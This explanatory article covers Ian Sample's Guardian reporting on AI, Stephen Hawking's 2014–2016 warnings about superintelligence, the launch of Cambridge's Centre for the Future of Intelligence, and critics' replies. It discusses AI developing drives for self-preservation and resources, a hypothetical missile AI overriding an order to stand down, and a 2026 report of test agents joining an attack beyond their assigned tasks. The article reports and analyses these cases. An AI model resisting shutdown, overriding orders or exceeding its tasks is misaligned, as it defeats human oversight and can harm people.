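# Ian Sample's Guardian coverage of Stephen Hawking and early warnings about superintelligence

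## Ian Sample and the record of his reporting on AI

Ian Sample is the science editor of the Guardian, a British newspaper, and reported on artificial intelligence (AI) there in the 2010s. Between 2014 and 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others warned that advanced AI might escape human control, and some AI researchers disputed the warning. In October 2016, the University of Cambridge launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) to study such questions. Sample's traceable coverage of these events is limited for a science editor. Four or five articles on AI from 2015 to 2017 appear to be his, and no report by him on the CFI has been found.

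### Career

Sample holds a PhD in biomedical materials from Queen Mary, University of London. Before joining the Guardian in 2003, he was a journalist at New Scientist and a journal editor at the Institute of Physics. These details come from the National Observer's author page, *Ian Sample*. Common Dreams' author page, also titled *Ian Sample*, has them in nearly the same words, so both sites probably took them from one supplied biography.

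He also wrote *Massive: The Hunt for the God Particle*, a book about the search for the Higgs boson, a particle whose existence would be evidence of a field that gives other particles their mass. In July 2012, when the CERN laboratory near Geneva announced the discovery, Sample attended the press conference and then explained the result on American television, in PBS NewsHour's *What the discovery of the Higgs boson means for science*. The presenter, who introduced him as the Guardian's science correspondent, asked why the laboratory's director would not say outright that this was the Higgs. Sample replied that the physicists had "definitely found a particle", but that theory allowed for more than one kind of Higgs boson and finding out which kind they had might take a couple of years. He added that senior people at CERN would bet their houses on its being some kind of Higgs. The interview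 shows him separating what specialists had measured from what they only expected. Making that distinction is also most of the difficulty in reporting on AI, though the interview doesn't show how he handled it there.

The Association of British Science Writers named him British Science Journalist of the Year for 2023. Its *Award Winners 1966-2023* lists two earlier prizes. He shared one with Rob Evans for a 2004 article on Provigil, a drug that can keep pilots and combat troops awake for days, and won the other for a 2006 article about a tobacco farm in Kent that might supply a medicine. His publisher, Penguin, calls him the association's investigative journalist of the year in 2005, but the list has no such entry for that year. Penguin probably means the Provigil prize, if the association presented its 2004 awards the following year.

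Sample covers many subjects besides AI. The National Observer's page carries seven of his more recent stories, none of them about AI. Their subjects include microplastics in arteries, moths circling lamps and a nuclear fusion record. He also presents the Guardian's *Science Weekly* podcast, and the 2026 episode notes on Live Radio UK's page for the podcast describe him as co-host and science editor.

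### Four terms

Much of the dispute over Hawking's warnings turns on what sort of machine the speaker has in mind.

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. In *'The Robots are Coming!'*, a paper on recurring fears of computers, the design historian Atkinson (2017) gives the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

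General AI is a system that can learn and apply what it knows across many kinds of task, as people do. Atkinson's stricter definition requires success at any intellectual task a human could perform. An example of general AI would be a single program that learned bookkeeping one month and chemistry the next, then used its bookkeeping to budget its chemistry experiments. Such a system was hypothetical when Hawking gave his warnings.

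Some of the systems that made headlines then are hard to classify as narrow or general AI. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built a program that learned several Atari video games from the images on the screen, and then built AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in autumn 2015 and the leading professional Lee Sedol by four to one in March 2016. Atkinson discusses both programs under general AI because they learned by practice. By the definitions used here they were narrow, since AlphaGo played only Go. But the victories showed that a machine could acquire a skill its makers had not spelled out for it, which bears on the question of control. Atkinson also cites Libratus, a poker program that beat four of the world's best players over 20 days in early 2017. Its makers had given it the rules and left it to play trillions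 of hands against itself, and its bluffing surprised them.

Superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Deep Blue outclassed people only at chess, while a superintelligence would also outclass them at physics, persuasion and military planning. No one had built such a machine when Hawking spoke, so every claim about its behaviour was a forecast.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that could kill everyone is one example. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe of unprecedented scale, but it would not count as an existential risk unless it left the survivors unable to recover.

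### The AI articles

The entries below rest mostly on scholars, bloggers and teachers who happened to cite Sample's work. Their citations are a weaker source for a journalist's bylines than library databases would be.

- June 2015: "AI: will the machines ever rise up?" This article could not be consulted. Nothing said here about Sample or the AI debate draws on its contents or guesses at them.
- 20 May 2016: "AI will create 'useless class' of human, predicts bestselling historian", a report on Yuval Noah Harari. The byline is probably Sample's, on evidence weighed below.
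- 27 June 2016: "Big screens and small point to a robot takeover. Should we be worried now?" Atkinson's reference list has this under Sample's name, on page 16 of the Guardian.
- 19 July 2017: a report on a proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box". The roboticist who made the proposal, Winfield (2017), in *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, credits the Guardian's coverage to Sample, and Genethique's *An ethical black box urgently required for robots* supplies the date.
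- 5 November 2017: "Computer says no: why making AIs fair, accountable and transparent is crucial". New York University's engineering school credits the piece to Sample (2017), in *Computer Says No*, as does an online casebook for students, H2O's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

The evidence for the last four is also a headline, a date or another writer's credit, not Sample's own text. The list is a minimum because 2014, 2018 and most of 2015 remain unchecked. Those gaps matter because Hawking's first warnings date from 2014. None of the four known headlines mentions Hawking.

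The list may also count one article twice. Atkinson's article is dated 27 June 2016, almost exactly a year after the June 2015 one. Newspapers often use different headlines in print and online, and Atkinson's references reach back to June 2015, so the two entries could be the same article, with the wrong year in one of them. They could equally be two articles, and only the Guardian's archive would settle it.

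Atkinson's references also allow a comparison between Sample and his colleagues. After what he calls "a quick look" at about 18 months of the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, Atkinson listed 34 significant articles on AI. Sample wrote one of them, while Alex Hern, another Guardian journalist, and John Naughton wrote four each. The count is rough, because Atkinson does not explain what made an article significant and his list omits the Harari report. But it is enough to show that AI at the Guardian was not mainly Sample's subject, so a reader who wants to know how the paper treated Hawking's warnings has to look well beyond his articles.

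The subject of the 2017 report on robots is the easiest to establish without the article, because Winfield set out the proposal himself. He and his co-author had presented their paper that July at a robotics conference at the University of Surrey. They proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the relevant internal state of the machine. Investigators could use this record to reconstruct an accident, and Winfield argued that no one could investigate one properly without it. The proposal concerns robots that engineers could already build, and does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

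### Harari and the "useless class"

In 2016 Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, was about to publish *Homo Deus*, a sequel about the future. Slashdot's *AI Will Create 'Useless Class' Of Human, Predicts Bestselling Historian*, a post on a technology forum, preserves the headline and date of the Guardian's report but gives no byline. Afflictor's blog post *None Of This Puts Us In The Realm Of The Gods* credits Sample, introducing a passage on Harari as "From Ian Sample at the Guardian". It describes *Homo Deus* as due later that year, which fits a report from May 2016. The attribution relies on one blogger, but it is more likely right than wrong, because bloggers generally copy bylines from the page they are quoting and no other name has turned up for this article.

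In *The rise of the useless class*, Harari (2017) argues that no law of nature protects people from mass unemployment caused by machines. He grants that this old fear has never come true, because new occupations replaced the old ones and people always remained better than machines at something. But if highly intelligent, non-conscious algorithms come to do almost everything better than humans, he argues, the economy will have no use for a great many people. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Harari among them, quotes the harshest version of the idea, from *Homo Deus*. There he wrote that the new class "will not merely be unemployed — it will be unemployable".

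Harari gave a fuller account of the reasoning in a talk in London in September 2016. Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal BMJ, wrote it up the next day in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*. Harari argued that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but machines are now taking that over too, from taxi driving to brain surgery. Armies have already partly made this shift, from millions of conscripts to small groups who control drones and fight cyber wars. A small "superclass" would own the technology, and everyone else would lose economic power and, with it, political power. The rich might then use biotechnology to make themselves cleverer and longer-lived, until the two classes became separate species.

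Smith reports that Harari offered this "as a distant possibility", which is much milder than the Guardian's headline that AI "will create" the useless class. It would be unfair to attribute the difference to Sample, even if the report is his. The talk came four months after the article, editors commonly write headlines, and the introduction to Harari's own 2017 essay also describes the AI revolution as creating an "unworking class", without a "might". Harari seems to have stated the idea more firmly on some occasions than on others.

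The history of such forecasts gives some reason for doubt. Atkinson recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected technology to solve the problem of subsistence by 2030 and to leave people with perhaps a fifteen-hour working week. Keynes assumed that there would be no important wars or population growth, and that most people would be content with enough. Atkinson notes that other kinds of work, above all in services, absorbed the great majority of displaced workers in the past. But he accepts that this cannot go on forever, and thinks it may fail once machines can do jobs that call for creativity and intuition. He and Harari therefore agree on the logic, but whether machines will get that far, and how soon, remains open.

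Harari's worry involves different machines from Hawking's, though the two are easy to confuse. Many narrow systems, each better than people at one job, would be enough to produce a useless class, even if their owners fully controlled them. Harari told his London audience that machines were less likely to destroy people than to push them aside, though he added that being irrelevant might be worse. If most of humanity permanently lost its place, the outcome could arguably meet the second half of the definition of existential risk, even without any loss of control over the machines.

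### Who reported the Centre's launch

Hawking spoke at the Centre's launch on 19 October 2016. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016) includes a transcript of the speech. The Guardian ran a report the same day, which a search listing credits to Alex Hern, not to Sample, who was a prominent science writer at the paper and wrote about AI.

No independent citation has turned up to confirm Hern's byline. Atkinson's references, the most promising place to look, list four articles by Hern from 2016. Judging by their titles, they are about Go, a computer that learns, self-driving cars and the year ahead. Atkinson cites several other Guardian pieces from that October but none on the launch, so the omission is not evidence about who wrote the launch article. The only evidence is the listing, which supports Hern's byline.

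The closest connection between Sample's known articles and the Centre is Winfield, who told a UK parliamentary committee that he was an associate fellow there. Sample covered Winfield's work nine months after the Centre opened, but that was not coverage of the Centre itself. Winfield's own post about the black box paper presents it as a conference paper on robot accidents.

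## What Hawking and others said, and the launch of the Cambridge centre

Hawking's speech at the Centre's launch repeated, in places word for word, arguments he had been making since the spring of 2014. The earlier statements matter because they contain most of his reasoning, little of which fit in a speech of about 400 words.

### The warnings of 2014

Hawking first made the argument on 1 May 2014 in an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Transcendence* was a Hollywood film about superhuman AI, and the four wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". The website io9 headlined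 its report *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*. This reversed their meaning, because the mistake they described was ignoring AI.

They sorted the dangers by how soon each might come. Militaries were already considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and dislocation. Further ahead, machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

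They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously. They named four institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to CSER, according to its article *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, though the newspaper's notes on the authors don't mention this.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in a tweet that August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*). At an MIT symposium on 24 October, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

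Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms" and called for an international regulatory framework. The longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* is more tentative. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some oversight, "maybe" national and international. The demon comparison vividly illustrates overconfidence, but Musk gave no reason in either quotation to think that AI's makers would lose control as the sorcerer does.

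Hawking's most quoted warning came on 2 December 2014, in reply to a BBC question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which included software that learned to predict his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he said primitive AI had already proved very useful, but "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". But a species can be superseded without dying out, and the answers the BBC printed do not explain how being superseded would lead to human extinction.

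In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014) asked Bostrom about the interview. He said the threat was not immediate, since humans still clearly controlled drones, driverless cars and factory robots. But he expected machine intelligence to surpass biological intelligence eventually, with "significant existential risks" in the transition.

### The open letter of January 2015

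The next statement was much milder. It followed a private conference in Puerto Rico, which CSER organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark belonged to. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, announced that more than 70 people had signed it, among them Hawking, Musk, Russell, Bostrom and DeepMind's three founders. Thousands more signed later.

The letter's passage on benefits closely follows the Independent article, including the remark that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. The article then says that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The letter contains no such warning and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Its signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", in fields from law and economics to computer security, and summed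 up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

That mildness helps explain why such a range of people signed. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. People could sign whether or not they thought Hawking's fears were realistic, so the signatures are good evidence that they supported safety research, but not that they agreed with him. The fears did appear in a longer document that accompanied the letter, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published that document as a paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The document closed with a concern from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research director, that people could one day lose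 control of superintelligent systems.

### Hawking's argument, step by step

Hawking explained his views most fully that October, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers. Together with the Independent article, they show which claims he argued for and which he merely asserted.

Hawking's argument has four steps. Brains and computers do not differ deeply in what they can achieve, so computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it. A machine that did so could redesign itself faster and faster, and it could develop a will that conflicts with ours. None of his statements includes all four steps, and his launch speech leaves out self-redesign.

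In the speech, Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, said "I believe there is no deep difference" between what brains and computers can achieve, but he gave no reason. The Independent article argues that brains are arrangements of particles that perform computations, and that no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing more advanced ones. This assumes that intelligence is a matter of computation, which the article does not defend. It also shows only that a better arrangement could exist, not whether or when engineers can find it. Hawking told Reddit's users not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would happen in their lifetimes.

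Hawking then said it "follows" that computers can emulate human intelligence and exceed it. Emulation does follow if computers can achieve whatever brains can, but exceeding human intelligence also requires the article's stronger claim that matter can compute better than brains do. The University of Cambridge gave a more practical reason in its launch release: machines would be free of the brain's limited memory and slow biochemical processing. When a Reddit user doubted that anything could become more intelligent than its creator, Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples refute the doubt as a general rule, but they are less relevant to engineering because neither apes nor parents design their offspring's minds.

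The Independent article credits the idea of runaway self-improvement to Irving Good, a mathematician who wrote in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Hawking said on Reddit that the process would start when an AI became better than people at designing AI. It could then improve itself without human help, which might lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails.

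Hawking gave a reason to expect machines to improve themselves repeatedly, but no reason to expect them to do it quickly. Improvement speeds up only if each advance makes the next one quicker to find, and advances could become harder to find as the easy gains run out. His confidence also varied. In May 2014 he said machines "could" improve themselves, in December that full AI "would" take off on its own, and in October 2015 that people "may" face an intelligence explosion.

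Hawking dealt with conflict in one sentence of the speech, about a "will of its own" that is at odds with ours, which sounds like rebellion. He had made a different argument on Reddit, after a teacher of AI complained that the press presented Hawking's views as a belief in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented such views and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared humanity to ants whose hill is about to be flooded by a hydroelectric project, even though the engineer in charge has nothing against ants.

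A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that a machine would have no such history. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could have any goals. But he replied, drawing on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that surviving and controlling more resources would help a system reach almost any goal. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably develop drives to do both, and might take resources that people need.

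Bostrom's best-known example has the same structure. Murray Shanahan, who led Imperial College London's part in the Centre, described it to the college's Nancy Mendoza as an AI that is told to make paperclips and becomes so good at it that it devotes all of Earth's resources, and eventually those of outer space, to making them.

This is the best-argued step in Hawking's case. It depends on designers failing to give the machine suitable goals, not on the machine spontaneously developing a will. Hawking did not try to show that designers would fail. He said that learning how to create beneficial AI might take decades, so researchers should start before "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

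### The speech and its headlines

Hawking gave about 90 words of the launch speech to AI's benefits and about 65 to its dangers. He hoped that AI would amplify human minds and perhaps help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature, and he said people would "surely" aim to eradicate disease and poverty. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?* went well beyond this when it summarised the benefits as the eradication of disease and poverty and "the conquest of climate change".

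Most of the dangers Hawking named in the speech do not depend on superintelligence. He said that AI "will" bring powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy, but only that it "could" develop a will of its own. He had written on Reddit that if machines produce everything people need, everyone can live in luxurious leisure provided the wealth is shared, but most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

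Hawking then said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", the line that headlines took up. The University of Cambridge (2016) had published the sentence in a notice the day before and built the headline of its launch release around it. The BBC quoted it, along with the next sentence, "We do not yet know which", under a video called *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*. City AM, a London business paper, instead led with his view that AI research is "crucial to the human race", while The Long and Short, an online magazine, titled its piece *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016).

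The quotation is accurate, and it's fair to call it Hawking's own summary, since he introduced it with "In short". Taken alone, though, it omits his conditional warning that AI could be the last event in civilisation's history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It also leaves out middling results, such as a richer world with worse inequality, which his own list of dangers makes easy to imagine. He had earlier been more cautious, writing in the 2014 article that AI was "potentially" the best or worst thing to happen to humanity and on Reddit that it was "likely to be" one or the other. In 2016 he said it "will be", without offering a new argument for the change.

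### The Centre

Hawking told the launch audience that he was "very glad that someone was listening to me". He already worked with some of them as an adviser to CSER. Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who became the Centre's academic director, had founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER developed the proposal for the Centre with CRASSH, the university's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, which funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million for the Centre. Price writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that the money was to last ten years. Cambridge led the project, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

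The new centre was to be separate from CSER and cover a wider subject than CSER's work on AI. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said the new centre would place concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context", alongside topics such as different kinds of intelligence and autonomous drones.

The first seven projects, planned for an initial three years, reflect that. The launch release names four, which cover science and value, responsible innovation, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. To show why transparency matters, Shanahan told Mendoza about an image program that could tell jaguars from leopards and cheetahs but had identified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar. He argued that when a machine recommends a medical treatment or an arrest, people need to know how it reached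 the decision. Imperial also planned work on the "space of possible minds" with Cambridge researchers who study crows and their relatives. Long-term control remained on the agenda too. Stephen Cave, the executive director, told Guihaire (2016), in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, that the Centre would study how to give intelligent systems "goals aligned with human values".

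At the launch Price called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event" and said he wanted to build a broad community with the expertise to make the best of it. He had set out his reasons that April in written evidence to Parliament, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described Good's attempt to put a price on an ultra-intelligent machine. Good cited an estimate that Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the economy and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead cause a loss of that size. Price thought that people knew little more fifty years later. He asked the government for a standing body to monitor the future of AI, with an explicit long-term remit so that nearer concerns would not always push the subject aside.

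Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who had worked on AI for more than 50 years, also spoke. She sat on the Centre's advisory board and had signed the 2015 letter, but her worry was nearly the opposite of Hawking's fear of overly competent machines. She worried that people would trust machines too far, saying that AI "has limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use". Guihaire's report shortened this to a warning about misuse and left out the limitations.

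She told the BBC that she was not worried about imminent extinction, and she was less convinced than Hawking that AI was advancing very fast. But the enthusiasm, in Japan at least, for using robots to care for elderly and sick people scared her, because she thought such care might be dehumanising.

By 2026 Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, was the Centre's executive director. Cave had become academic director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was associate director. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, Cave also co-directed that institute, which houses both the Centre and CSER within the university.

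The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists five research programmes. "Kinds of intelligence" compares machines with humans and other animals, and "AI: Trust and society" examines fairness, accountability and democracy. "AI: Narratives and justice" looks at how different cultures see AI, and "AI: Innovation & Praxis" develops tools and includes work on AI in creative processes. Hawking's question falls mainly under "AI: Futures and responsibility", which studies how AI's long-term development can be "demonstrably safe and maximally beneficial to humanity".

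## The sceptical researchers and the replies to them

Critics responded to Hawking within days of the BBC interview. On 6 December 2014, Ingham and Mollard published the reactions of several academics who thought his warning was overblown. A member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control replied to the same interview in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an article in the repository of Goldsmiths, University of London. After the 2016 launch speech, another critic responded in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

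These critics held different positions. Some thought machines would never match the human mind, while others thought it would take many decades. Some expected any disaster to come from careless people using limited machines. Some thought talk of extinction was itself harmful because it drew attention away from more pressing problems. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken the others.

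### Machines lack something that minds have

The Goldsmiths author called Hawking "simultaneously wrong and right", agreeing that AI might threaten humanity but denying that computers would ever replicate everything the human mind does. The author gave three arguments for the second claim.

One argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer questions about Chinese stories. The person gives good answers but understands nothing, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. In another argument, the author claims that if a robot could have conscious sensations, so could a cup of tea, and that anyone who finds this absurd should reject machine consciousness too. The article is too short to explain why a conscious robot would imply a conscious cup of tea. The last argument comes from the mathematical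 physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians verify some of their claims by means that no algorithm can reproduce.

Mathieu Lafourcade, a language specialist at the University of Montpellier, told AFP that chess software plays better than people without being more intelligent than them. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, also spoke to AFP and thought the biggest barrier was motivation. He said that evolution has hard-wired people to survive and that it would be very difficult to build that drive into a machine.

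The Chinese Room is less reassuring than it seems, because Searle's rule-follower still gives the right answers. Searle denied only that the machine understands them, while Hawking feared what machines might do. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this reply in December 2014 in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He wrote that an advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or turn malicious, but might wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals, as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

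Muehlhauser also answered Tucker in his article. Citing Stuart Russell, he argued that survival is useful for almost any goal, a point Hawking later made on Reddit. If that is right, an AI would not need a built-in survival instinct to try to preserve itself. But the argument is about how a very good planner would behave, and in 2014 there was no such planner to observe.

Penrose's argument is different because it implies that there is something machines cannot do. Later evidence makes it less reassuring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before their release that November, these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's theorem,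 so the black-hole results are the better evidence of something like insight.

No list of successes could disprove Penrose's claim, which is about what algorithms can do in principle. But if machines can solve open problems in physics without mathematical insight, their lack of it gives people little protection.

### General AI is too distant to worry about

Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds University, told Ingham and Mollard that full AI would not come in his lifetime and was "still many decades" away at the current rate of progress. He said robots did badly in open places full of noise, movement and unfamiliar objects because they lacked the common sense that people use to interpret such scenes. Tucker made a similar point about BigDog and WildCat, the four-footed robots built by the American firm Boston Dynamics, which he called incredible tools that still had a person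 directing them.

The field's history supported this caution. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote in a book quoted by AFP that since 1956 people had repeatedly predicted that AI would arrive within 15 to 25 years, and that none of these predictions had come true. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, complained that Hawking had no data to support the idea of a technology that would develop separately from humans. The 2016 critic in The Conversation added that even DeepMind's Go program merely refined methods from the 1980s, and that its gains came from more data and processing power.

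Ganascia was right about the data, but nobody had data on how such a machine would behave, so the lack of it didn't favour either side. Armstrong's point also applies to both sides, since researchers who forecast badly can overestimate the wait as well as underestimate it. The critic who made the remark about Go assumed, without arguing for it, that more data and processing power would not eventually produce a different kind of ability.

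Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern never depended on AI coming soon. He wrote in the World Economic Forum article that he and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists generally did. They wanted research to start anyway, because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades. A December 2014 article in The Conversation, whose author shared Hawking's concern, quotes the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff making the same argument in 1967. Solomonoff saw "no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future", but wanted many people to think about the dangers first, partly because he expected the breakthrough to be sudden.

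Muehlhauser also reported a recent survey of the most-cited living AI scientists about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI able to match or beat a typical person in most professions. The scientists strongly expected it within the century, though they thought the date very hard to predict, and they expected superintelligence to follow within a few decades. They divided their probabilities among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe". On average they gave 40% to "on balance good", the highest figure, and 8% to existential catastrophe.

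Both sides can use these numbers. The scientists were much more hopeful than Hawking sounded, and even Muehlhauser, whose institute was devoted to the problem, wrote that the figure for catastrophe was "just 8%". Still, 8% is a high probability for the worst possible outcome. The average also doesn't show whether most respondents were mildly worried or a few were very worried. Muehlhauser warned against relying on the survey at all, because people who build AI systems are not experts in long-term forecasting and have a mixed record at it. He concluded that people should distrust any confident claim that such machines were near or far off.

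Since then the evidence on AI's ability has changed quickly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

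The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a top score of 15.8% less than eight months after the index first appeared. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model reached 41.3% in November 2026, about sixteen times the best result thirteen months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% in the same comparison, so one model accounts for much of the latest jump.

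Some of the earlier rise came from giving the agents more help. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours for each project, supplied more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise the work until that agent accepted it. The 2025 agents might have done better with the same help. The Center also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

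These results undermine Cohn's estimate, which he tied to the rate of progress in 2014. They are weaker evidence against his point about messy surroundings, because the index excludes physical work. Anthropic reports a rise from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics test between two successive Fable models, but the test is a simulation rather than a real crowded room. Mazeika and colleagues also left out teamwork and any job that involves dealing with a client. They note that even a perfect score would not prove that an AI equals people at all remote work.

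Results from a real workplace are more modest. The research group Epoch AI tried AI models on its own routine tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it sets for its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. They suggest that benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities, because their designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the newest two, and none met the employee standard.

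So it is much harder than it was in 2014 to dismiss general AI as a problem for another generation, although it has not clearly arrived. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, not whether superintelligence would threaten humanity. An entirely obedient system could complete every project, and one that completed none could still do terrible damage if someone connected it to the wrong equipment.

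### The danger is careless use of limited systems

The Goldsmiths author worried most about weapons that can attack without human intervention, because current AI is unlike human intelligence. The author argued that when two poorly designed systems face each other, each may respond to the other's moves and rapidly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. The author called this "artificial stupidity" and accepted that it might threaten humanity's existence even if no machine became cleverer than people.

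The 2016 critic in The Conversation imagined an AI that controls America's nuclear missiles during the Cold War and has the job of deterring a surprise attack. A reactor accident in the arsenal knocks out the power grid, and the AI infers from the fallout and the disruption that the Soviet Union has attacked. The president tells it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so it concludes that someone is coercing him and launches the missiles. The critic blamed human incompetence for the result and compared it to a faulty autopilot.

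The missile story is meant as an alternative to Hawking's fear, but the two have a lot in common. Hawking too had said that malice was not the danger. In the missile story, people give a machine a goal and great power, and it overrides an order to stop because the order seems to conflict with the goal. The main difference is that Hawking's machine understands the world very well, whereas the missile system misreads it. Safeguards against one kind of failure, such as a reliable off switch, would often help with the other, though a superintelligence might get round them.

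The supporter of Hawking who wrote in The Conversation in 2014 treated the two dangers as continuous. The writer observed that people already delegate responsibility to machines to save time and money, and that some blamed computer trading for much of the 1987 stock market crash. A chain of small errors, perhaps starting with badly transcribed speech and a worse translation, might corrupt a machine's instructions. Such systems could be so fast that people would find them hard to repair or even turn off. Boden made a related complaint at the Centre's launch, that people would trust limited machines too far.

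More recent evidence does not fully match either description. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents under test at OpenAI joined an attack on another company while recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks.

The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects to reports that the AI had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI for not having proper security measures. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the AI off at any time if they had been paying attention. He also dislikes comparing the agents to a natural phenomenon like a virus, because this draws attention away from the company that built and ran them.

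Ball and Mitchell make a good case about responsibility. If an engineer leaves a gate open, it is reasonable to blame the engineer for what gets out. But the agents' conduct was not artificial stupidity in the Goldsmiths author's sense, since they understood their task. Careless people and machines that exceed their instructions can both contribute to one accident.

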